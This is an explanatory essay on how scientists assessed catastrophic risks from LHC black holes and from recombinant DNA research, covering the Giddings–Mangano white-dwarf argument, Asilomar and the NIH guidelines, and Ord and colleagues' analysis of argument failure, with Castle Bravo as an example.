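Physicists expected any black hole this small to vanish almost as soon as it formed. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate energy and that the smallest do so fastest. One made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation directly, and Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, concede that Hawking's original derivation relied on assumptions that appear to be invalid. Other derivations avoid those assumptions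 and reach the same result. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay. An object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and ordinary particles could carry away all the conserved properties of a black hole made from quarks.

Cosmic rays provide a natural precedent that doesn't depend on any theory of evaporation. The LHC's design called for collisions between two protons with a combined energy of 14 TeV, or 14,000 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). When a cosmic-ray proton of energy E strikes a proton at rest, much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and the energy available for making new particles is roughly

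√(2 × E × m)

where m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.94 GeV. For this to equal 14,000 GeV, E must be 14,000² ÷ (2 × 0.94), or about 10⁸ GeV, which is 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays above 10²⁰ electronvolts. The same formula gives these about 430 TeV, some thirty times the energy of an LHC collision.

Such collisions are also common. Ellis and colleagues estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts have struck the Earth since it formed, while about 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced about a hundred thousand times as many such collisions on Earth as the whole LHC programme would.

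The argument from cosmic rays has the same gap for black holes that Dar and colleagues had found for strangelets. A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at almost the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, the Earth or the Sun would stop it, so their survival is evidence that charged black holes are harmless. But a neutral one would interact with matter only through gravity. It would need to cross about three million kilometres of rock to stop, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter, so it would pass straight through the planet. At the LHC, the two protons arrive from opposite directions with equal energy, so if they made black holes, a few might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

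So the Earth's survival doesn't prove that stable, neutral black holes would be harmless. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows them, because the process that would remove a black hole's charge closely resembles the one that makes it evaporate. They still assumed that such black holes exist and asked what would happen.

### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

*LHC Black Hole Reassurance*, a 2024 blog post by the physicist 4gravitons, shows how easy it is to get this question wrong. In an earlier post, he had given readers a short calculation to try themselves. He imagined a black hole inside the Earth that absorbed only what crossed its horizon, the surface from which nothing escapes, and found that it wouldn't double in size before the stars burned out. Then a friend thought harder about the problem and found Giddings and Mangano's paper.

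The simple calculation treated the Earth as uniform, but almost all of its mass is concentrated in nuclei. A black hole that meets a nucleus will probably absorb all of it, even though the nucleus is far bigger than the black hole's horizon. Giddings and Mangano calculated how close a nucleus must be for the black hole's gravity to overcome the electrical forces that hold the nucleus in place. This distance is much larger than the horizon, so the black hole grows much faster than the blogger had supposed. Once this distance exceeded the width of an atom, they treated the surrounding rock as a fluid that flows in freely, which again exaggerates the growth.

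The results depend on the number of dimensions. With eight or more, a black hole would take hundreds of billions of years just to grow larger than an atom. With seven, it would take from six to more than eighty billion years to grow dangerous. With six, or with five in certain theories, it might destroy the Earth long before the Sun dies, and the estimate for one five-dimensional case was about 300,000 years. Giddings and Mangano wrote that such times were “too short to provide comfortable constraints”.

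The blogger, a physicist, was right that the Earth is safe, but his argument missed a step and so didn't show it. The step is easy to understand once someone points it out, but a reader of the first post would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

For the faster cases, Giddings and Mangano needed something dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs roughly the Sun's mass into a ball about the size of the Earth. They calculated that a 14 TeV black hole in six dimensions would stop after passing through at most 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre. A white dwarf of the Sun's mass has 13 × 10¹⁵ along its diameter. This is only twice as much, but they had chosen assumptions that lengthen the stopping distance. In seven dimensions the heaviest black holes could escape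 from such a star, but those would take more than 20 billion years to threaten the Earth.

Cosmic rays must have made many such black holes in white dwarfs. If the black holes were stable and grew quickly, they would have destroyed the stars, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. For this calculation, Giddings and Mangano reversed their assumptions and used the slowest possible growth, because slow growth would let a white dwarf survive even if the black holes were dangerous.

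They summarised the argument with one length, the crossover radius, beyond which gravity follows its ordinary law. If the crossover radius is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom), a black hole in the Earth grows too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, stable black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that still exist. Every possible value falls under at least one of these arguments, and values between 15 and 200 fall under both. This overlap leaves room for some error in either calculation.

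Neutron stars provide a further check because they are so dense that a neutral black hole would slow down within a tenth of a millimetre. But their strong magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano also considered neutrinos, which magnetic fields don't affect, and cosmic rays that hit a companion star.

Ellis and colleagues relied on this work in their official review for CERN and concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. Four of the review's five authors, including Mangano, worked in CERN's own theory division. The five also estimated that natural collisions across the universe have equalled 10³¹ LHC programmes. The white dwarfs are much better evidence than this number, because nearly all those collisions happened in ordinary stars, which can't stop a neutral black hole.

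In 2010 John Ellis told *Physics World* that there had been no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them a “foregone conclusion”, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. He may have been right that physicists expected to find no danger. But before 2008 they had no observational argument that covered stable, neutral black holes, and with certain numbers of dimensions, such black holes would have been dangerous if they existed.

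### Plaga's objection

Rainer Plaga, a German physicist, accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations but thought they had left out a possibility. They had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. Plaga proposed one that evaporates slowly while small and radiates more strongly as it grows. In his example, the black hole would reach about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second and then radiate energy as fast as it absorbed matter, giving off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth's interior. In a white dwarf, the same black hole would be too faint to detect and would leave the star intact for billions of years, so the survival of white dwarfs couldn't rule it out.

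Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied within weeks, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, that Plaga had overstated the black hole's radiated power by a factor of 10²³. In Hawking's theory, larger black holes are cooler and dimmer, and one with the radius Plaga had chosen, 10⁻⁵ centimetres, should emit about a tenth of a microwatt. They traced the mistake to his use of a formula for ordinary four-dimensional black holes, which have a radius of only about 10⁻²⁵ centimetres at a mass of one kilogram.

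Plaga answered that he had followed a published theory by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, and had used the ordinary formula only to set the scale at one mass. This is a weak defence of his example, because at that mass the black hole was still in a range of sizes where, as he admitted, nobody knew whether the ordinary formula applied. In 2009 Casadio, Harms and colleagues used their own theory to argue against catastrophic growth. Plaga objected that they had kept one uncertain quantity below 10,000 kilograms without ruling out higher values.

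Plaga's other objection was simpler, and the reply didn't address it. Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes at least three times heavier than the mass at which quantum effects on gravity become strong, because nobody can reliably calculate how lighter ones behave. Plaga suggested that these lighter black holes might pass through white dwarfs. They would still have to be stable and neutral to be dangerous, contrary to what physicists expect, so this is a weak reason for alarm. But the objection does show that the bound covered the worst case only among black holes whose behaviour physicists could calculate.

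Plaga also asked CERN to raise the collision energy in small steps and look for signs of danger at each one. CERN did start well below the design energy, but it did so because of technical problems. The uneventful years since then don't rule out a slow disaster, since a black hole that needed 300,000 years to destroy the Earth would have shown no effects yet. The case against a slow disaster still depends on the evidence from white dwarfs.

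### A more powerful collider

The argument doesn't automatically extend to every future collider. Physicists have discussed a successor to the LHC with collisions at 100 TeV. By the formula above, a cosmic-ray proton would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts to match those collisions, fifty times more than for the LHC. Cosmic rays reach such energies, but those above that energy are a few thousand times rarer than those above 10¹⁷ electronvolts.

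Magnetic fields would also matter more for a 100 TeV collider. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a white dwarf with a field of a million gauss, about two million times the Earth's, can reduce the energy of incoming protons to below 4 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts before they reach its surface. Collisions on such a star can reach the LHC's energies but not those of a 100 TeV machine, so astronomers would need white dwarfs with weaker fields. The black holes could also be heavier, which would make them harder to stop. Physicists would therefore have to repeat the stopping and growth calculations for the new energies before relying on white dwarfs again.

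## How did biologists come to judge recombinant DNA safe?

Unlike physicists, who could test their fears against equations and measurements, biologists had no equation for the chance that a bacterium altered with recombinant DNA would start an epidemic. They therefore had to gather evidence for several years, while most of the work continued under containment.

### Berg's planned experiment

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually contains the instructions for making a particular protein. Bacteria carry some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy when they divide and sometimes pass to other bacteria. In the early 1970s biologists found enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and leave sticky ends, which made it easy to join DNA from different organisms. If a researcher puts a foreign gene on a plasmid and the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants all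 carry the gene. Stanley Cohen explains in *The Manipulation of Genes* that biologists call this molecular cloning because the bacteria form a clone, a line of genetically alike organisms.

Paul Berg wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry new genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In *Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA*, Jackson, Symons and Berg (1972) described joining the virus's DNA to three *E. coli* genes for digesting a sugar and some genes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, wanted to know whether bacteria would copy the SV40 DNA.

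In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object to putting genes from a tumour virus into a gut bacterium. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other colleagues and decided that autumn to postpone this step. Donald Fredrickson wrote as both a historian and a participant, having directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy.

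The hybrid DNA that Berg's group built couldn't have multiplied in *E. coli*. Harvard University's *SV40 Dimerization* explains that the group had cut the phage DNA at a site it needed intact to copy itself. The experiment that started the controversy would therefore have failed with this hybrid, though nobody had planned the flaw as a safeguard.

There was also some evidence about SV40 itself, from the millions of people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with the virus before anyone noticed. About 100 scientists who met at Asilomar in January 1973, two years before the famous conference, found no sign that those people had more cancer or different cancers. But this evidence was incomplete, and it concerned only the virus, not a gut bacterium that might produce the virus's genes inside someone for years.

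### The letters and the moratorium

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, then wrote to the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of the participants. They warned that researchers might soon create plasmids and viruses whose behaviour nobody could predict, and asked the Academy to set up a committee.

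The committee, which Berg chaired, published a second letter in July 1974 and asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. The first would use new plasmids to give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxin production that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. It asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plan to clone other animal DNA, although Cohen, Boyer and colleagues had already put toad genes into *E. coli*.

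The committee had no legal power and no evidence of harm. Every laboratory still observed the moratorium, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004). Compliance was easier because few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew one another. Some biologists thought the alarm excessive. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the committee had been less pompous.

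### Asilomar

The Asilomar conference opened on 24 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The organisers had invited people who did recombinant DNA research or planned to, and experts who could help assess its hazards.

Most of the biologists who had raised the fear were not specialists in infectious disease, the main expertise needed to judge whether a modified bacterium could spread from person to person. Many knew a great deal about DNA but little about epidemics. When a working group proposed elaborate safety rules, Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little.

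Those who studied animal genes had a further difficulty because, as Fredrickson points out, they needed to do the suspect experiments to find out whether these were dangerous. A gene might work in its new host and produce a toxin, make the host more infectious, or get into the DNA of a plant or animal. Nobody knew how likely any of these was, and assuming the worst at every step would have meant predicting a plague, so the participants couldn't rule out disaster with a worst-case calculation like the one for nitrogen in the air.

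They decided instead to require stronger barriers for experiments they guessed were riskier. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, persuaded them to supplement the usual physical containment with biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

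| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the host more dangerous | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of an agent that could cause disease or ecological harm | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
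| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

The classification relied heavily on intuition. For instance, cloning random pieces of mouse DNA required moderate containment and a weakened host, but toad DNA usually required only low containment, because warm-blooded animals seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. Participants also agreed to postpone some experiments, including cloning toxin genes and DNA from very dangerous microbes.

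On the last morning the organisers presented a draft they had spent the night writing, and only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such strict rules. Cohen said he couldn't support a statement whose wording he hadn't seen.

### The NIH guidelines

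An NIH committee adopted the draft as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with air locks, and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. EK1 was K-12, a strain that biologists had grown in laboratories since taking it from a patient at Stanford's hospital in the 1920s. EK2 was a version of K-12 so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain that tests in animals had confirmed to be this weak.

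Researchers could use a less secure laboratory if they used a safer strain. To clone random pieces of monkey DNA, they needed either a P3 laboratory and an EK3 strain or a P4 laboratory and an EK2 strain.

Even under the strict EK2 standard, one in 100 million bacteria could survive a spill. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 could survive. The size of a culture therefore mattered, and the Asilomar statement had postponed experiments with more than 10 litres if the product might be harmful.

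Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first EK2 strain. He had been among the most worried biologists, and in 1974 he sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions. His strain needed nutrients that were not available in the gut, and bile killed it. By 1977 his work on K-12 had convinced him that even the ordinary strain was safe for most experiments.

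### Feeding trials and the Falmouth meeting

Some of the evidence that changed biologists' minds already existed in 1975. Anderson and another British bacteriologist, William Smith, had studied what happens when people swallow K-12. The bacteria disappeared within days without settling in the gut, and they seemed unlikely to pass their plasmids to the bacteria already living there. Anderson and Smith presented this evidence at Asilomar. The working group on plasmids had considered such evidence too, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb it.

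In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that researchers could not turn K-12 into the cause of an epidemic by adding pieces of foreign DNA. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive stomach acid, attach to the gut, compete with the bacteria there, harm its host and reach new hosts. K-12 had lost much of what it needed to do this during half a century in laboratories, and one added gene was very unlikely to restore it all.

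This argument is the closest biologists came to the physicists' comparison of energy gained and energy lost. It has no numbers, but it identifies several conditions that would all have to favor the bacterium. It also concerns one strain, K-12, and is much less informative about what would happen if K-12 passed a dangerous gene to a hardier relative.

### The polyoma experiments

Virologists at the NIH, led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the second type of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked researchers to postpone. They chose polyoma, a relative of SV40, because it infects mice so readily that even a small hazard should show up.

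A dying bacterium would release viral DNA without the protein coat that normally gets a virus into cells, so biologists needed to know how infectious bare DNA is. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues found that injected polyoma DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. The infective dose was still only a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram, or roughly 20 million to 200 million copies. But mice that ate microgram amounts, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

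The team also put polyoma's complete DNA into weakened K-12. When each plasmid carried a single copy, the bacteria didn't infect mice that swallowed them or were injected with them. The virus's DNA is normally a ring. Joining it to a plasmid breaks the ring, and a mouse cell can't easily repair the break.

The results were less reassuring when a phage carried two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end. A cell can exchange DNA between the two copies and release one complete ring. Injections of this phage material infected some mice, although it was much less infectious than the virus. Light, Chowdhury and colleagues (1980) also reported, in *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half*, that part of polyoma's DNA could still cause tumours after bacteria had copied it. The experiments were still reassuring because the DNA rarely got out of the bacteria and into an animal's cells,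 and because a mouse was already far more likely to catch polyoma from another mouse than from the bacteria.

Polyoma was a demanding test of one kind of danger, but the results don't apply to toxins or hormones. Szeto, Hamer and colleagues had obtained a similar result with a plant virus, whose cloned DNA did not infect test plants (*Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, 1977). This evidence is weaker than it looks because a plasmid could have interrupted this virus's DNA in the same way.

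### Do genes already cross between species?

Some biologists argued that recombinant DNA was less new than it seemed. Bacteria pass plasmids to one another, even across species, and some viruses pick up genes from the animals they infect. Gut bacteria also live among dying human cells and the remains of food, so they have had many chances to take up foreign DNA. These biologists reasoned that if such combinations were likely to start plagues, many plagues would have started this way already.

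Many people were persuaded because species already exchange genes in nature, a precedent like the cosmic rays that strike the Moon. According to Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, the fear of breaching the barriers between species largely disappeared once biologists learned of these exchanges. The exchanges also answer Erwin Chargaff's complaint about disturbing a natural order, because species were never as separate as he supposed.

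This precedent is weaker than the one from cosmic rays. Physicists could count natural collisions and show that they were more energetic than those in a collider, but nobody could count how often gut bacteria had taken up a particular human gene, or show that the gene had worked in them. A laboratory can also put a gene next to the signals that make a bacterium use it heavily, which would rarely happen by chance. And some natural exchanges do harm people, since bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics this way. The argument shows that moving genes between species isn't dangerous in itself, but the danger of a particular transfer still depends on which gene is moved and where.

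In 1977, biologists found a better reason to think that random animal DNA would do little in a bacterium. Most animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria can't do this editing, so they usually can't make the protein even if they carry the gene. Some people at Asilomar had suspected that *E. coli* would copy animal genes without using them, but they didn't know why. This protects only against accidents, because a researcher can remove the interruptions first, and by 1978 biologists had made bacteria produce human insulin.

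### Why the rules relaxed

The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978. By then biologists had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and seen no harm. That record alone was weak evidence of safety. If something hasn't happened in N independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance in each trial is below about 3/N. For 250 investigations that is about one in 80, far too high a risk of a plague to accept. So the decision had to depend mainly on what biologists knew about K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli.

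The safety record later became much more convincing. Berg wrote in 2004 that researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. By the same formula, even 100 million would put the risk below about three in 100 million per experiment, if the experiments were similar and someone would have noticed any harm. Experiments differ a great deal, so the figure doesn't cover a new and more dangerous kind, but it is strong evidence that ordinary gene cloning isn't hazardous.

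Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were no longer regulated and that good high schools taught them. They wrote then, and Berg repeated in 2004, that the people who had seen no risk in 1975 were right. But they don't conclude that the caution was a mistake. Berg thinks it won the public's trust and helped scientists avoid restrictive laws. He and Singer recommend the same method for other uncertain hazards, starting with strict rules and changing them promptly as knowledge improves.

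Their defence of caution is reasonable, but it combines two claims. The first is that caution made sense because nobody knew the size of the risk and the delay was short. The second is that caution benefited the scientists politically, which would have been true even if the precautions had protected no one.

### What the critics say

Historians of the controversy have argued that politics did much to shape the consensus. Sheldon Krimsky described in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) how the organisers of Asilomar treated the problem as one of laboratory safety, which left out biological weapons, the genetic alteration of people and the question of who should decide. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) and earlier work that scientists later narrowed the safety question too, from many possible hazards to mostly whether K-12 could cause an epidemic by the time of the Falmouth meeting.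 She connects this change with scientists' wish to avoid legislation, competition between laboratories and countries, and the money companies were starting to invest.

Fredrickson's account supports part of this, although he is friendlier to the scientists. Berg himself drew up the final guest list for Asilomar. Science for the People, a group that included prominent molecular biologists, sent the meeting an open letter arguing that the public should take part in the decision, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted that no ecologists with a global point of view were there.

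Researchers also faced competitive pressure. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. In 1971 Watson, whom Lewis had never met, listed ways to force him to hand over the viruses. At Asilomar, Lewis was at first the only member of his working group to dissent from its report. He wanted researchers to wait for safer plasmids and phages, and a day later the others moved closer to his position.

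The scientists also stood to benefit from changing their minds. By late 1977, signatories of the 1974 letter were saying that their fears had been exaggerated while opposing bills in Congress to regulate the work. The rules were also relaxed before Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the polyoma results, although officials may already have known the findings because the NIH had carried out the experiments.

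Berg and Singer reply that Asilomar's agenda was deliberately narrow because the meeting lasted only three and a half days, the safety question was urgent, and the ethical problems of altering people or crops still seemed far off. Those are good reasons for leaving out genetic therapy but poor ones for leaving out weapons, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was secretly setting up a programme to develop biological weapons using genetic engineering.

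The critics have shown that scientists had reasons to welcome good news about laboratory safety and announced it with more confidence than the evidence of 1977 justified, but they haven't shown that the news was wrong. Biologists who disagreed had decades to find a harmful effect, and a researcher who found one would have become famous. So the fear of accidental plagues from ordinary gene cloning counts as settled, though much of the evidence came after the consensus had formed.

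### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists the conference's themes as dangerous microbes and biological weapons, AI combined with biotechnology, synthetic cells, the use of engineered organisms outside laboratories, and how to think about biotechnology's future. The main themes therefore included some subjects that the 1975 meeting had left out. The organisers also invited 60 younger leaders.

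The participants were much further from agreement than those of 1975. They produced 27 "entreaties" instead of one statement. Each had the support of at least 10 per cent of those attending, or about 30 people, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetic engineering, called the lack of a joint statement a failure. That seems harsh, since the 1975 participants had to agree only about one family of experiments that most of them understood.

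Other critics objected to the Asilomar model itself. An open statement in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and said scientists must not regulate themselves. In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) argued that self-regulation after Asilomar gained scientists autonomy at first but eventually made the public distrust them. Berg had claimed almost the opposite in 2004. Both could be right, because people may trust scientists who stop their own experiments and still resent being left out of later decisions.

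Michigan Public (2025) also reported discussion of mirror life, a proposed kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules. It quoted one interviewee who thought the stakes were much higher than in 1975. He had come to believe that researchers shouldn't be the only people with a say. He also doubted that a meeting like the first Asilomar could happen again, because the tools for altering genes are now cheap and people all over the world have them.

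## How far can a specialist's assurance of safety be trusted?

The specialists were right about the bomb, the colliders and recombinant DNA, but some of their arguments contained mistakes. The Brookhaven committee's case against black holes, for example, relied on an assumption about gravity that theorists were already questioning. So a reader who finds a tiny probability of catastrophe in a safety report also needs to know how likely the report is to be wrong.

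### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. All three were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. The possibility that the reasoning is unsound, which the figure leaves out, is *argument failure*. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

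P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers have to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely catastrophe is if it is flawed. Ord and colleagues imagine a solid-looking argument with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and assume that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also only one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives a risk of one in a million, on top of the reported risk of about one in a billion. The total is roughly a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so calculating the one in a billion more precisely would hardly change it.

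The same applies to a claim that something is impossible, such as Bethe's about igniting the atmosphere. The claim sets P(X|A) to zero but doesn't change the second half of the formula.

Serious flaws in scientific papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Physicists assessing whether an experiment could destroy the Earth are presumably more careful than the average biomedical researcher, and many flaws leave a paper's conclusion intact. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes how a magnet unit at the LHC blew apart during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, a mistake that four engineering reviews also missed.

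P(X|not A) is harder to estimate because it depends on what else we know. An error in calculating how fast hot air loses energy would not have made the Trinity test dangerous, since the bomb was far too small to heat enough air. But if a report is someone's only reason for thinking an experiment safe, a flaw in it leaves them with whatever they believed before reading it.

### Theory, model and calculation

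Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the reliability of an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory of gravity. She builds a model by choosing which bodies to include and measuring their positions, speeds and masses, and then calculates the chance of a collision. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are good enough for the purpose, and C means that the calculations are correct, then

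P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The probability that a calculation is correct doesn't depend on whether the theory and model are sound, because the arithmetic can be right even when the theory is wrong. But a model is less likely to be good enough if the theory behind it is bad.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. He estimated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which is at least a hundred times too young. Nobody knew then that radioactive decay produces heat. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a failed calculation, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues chose a hydrogen bomb test as their example of a failed model.

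### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded an experimental device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses easily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers at Los Alamos treated as inert. But the fast neutrons from fusion also broke up the lithium-7, making more tritium.

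The Castle Bravo explosion released 15 megatons. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died. The bomb's designers knew that a mistake could kill people, and they worked at the laboratory that had produced LA-602, the report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

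*Castle Bravo* (2013), a history from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the scientists running the nuclear test had asked the designers for the largest yield the device might produce. A radiotelegram sent eleven days before the explosion put it at 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to set safe distances for aircraft using his own, higher figure. The explosion yielded 15 megatons, so the best estimate was far too low but the upper limit held. This is somewhat reassuring about the settled physics cases, which relied mainly on worst-case bounds, though less so than if the yield had stayed below the limit.

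According to the same history, a 7-megaton test that spring produced a cloud of similar size, so Bravo would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even if its yield had matched the prediction. The agency has some reason to defend the people who ran the tests, but if its account is right, the islanders were exposed because planners failed to predict the fallout, rather than the yield. Before each test, planners marked out the area where they expected harmful fallout. Their rules did not allow that area to include inhabited islands, but the fallout from Bravo reached them.

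### What independent arguments add

Any argument for safety could be wrong, but a second argument can protect against that. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes because its evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars would still count if the theory that black holes evaporate turned out to be wrong.

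Dar and colleagues' argument for a bound on the risk from strangelets is less reliable, because it has about 30 steps. Even if the chance of a mistake at each step were only one in 10,000, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, which is more than a million times the yearly risk it was meant to rule out.

In 2005, five years after the RHIC collider at Brookhaven began running, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a different gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying collisions are rare, because anyone able to ask about them must live on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk below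 one in a trillion per year. The gap mattered most for the fear that a collision might change empty space itself, because we could not survive to observe that change as we could observe a distant star exploding.

Ord and colleagues also asked how good the LHC's safety case needed to be. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths (the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill). If a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues knew of no argument that it was that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

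This is probably too harsh, whichever way "flaw" is read. If it means a serious error somewhere in the safety case, the other arguments would usually still hold, so 0.15 per cent looks far too high. If it means all the arguments fail together, one in 10,000 looks too high. But the arguments aren't fully independent, since one mistake about gravity could undermine several of them.

Ord and colleagues admit that their own paper might be wrong. (It does wrongly describe lithium-7 as decaying, when lithium-7 is stable unless something hits it.) They reply that the possibility of error in their paper does little to support the original report. Even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that they are right to raise the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million, someone who weighs both possibilities should put the risk at about one in ten million.

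### How small does the risk have to be?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent argued that the bounds for RHIC were not reassuring even if they were sound. He multiplied them by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get expected deaths. Dar and colleagues' main bound, two in 100 million over ten years, allows up to 120, and the most cautious of Jaffe and colleagues' bounds, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. (By the same method, the three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945.) Kent thinks no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone, with the same expected deaths, should be at least as unacceptable.

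Multiplying the bound by the world's population is an ordinary way to compare risks of different sizes, though Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it “absurd”. Kent wrote that the figures were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. He was asking only whether the limits were reassuring without the theoretical arguments.

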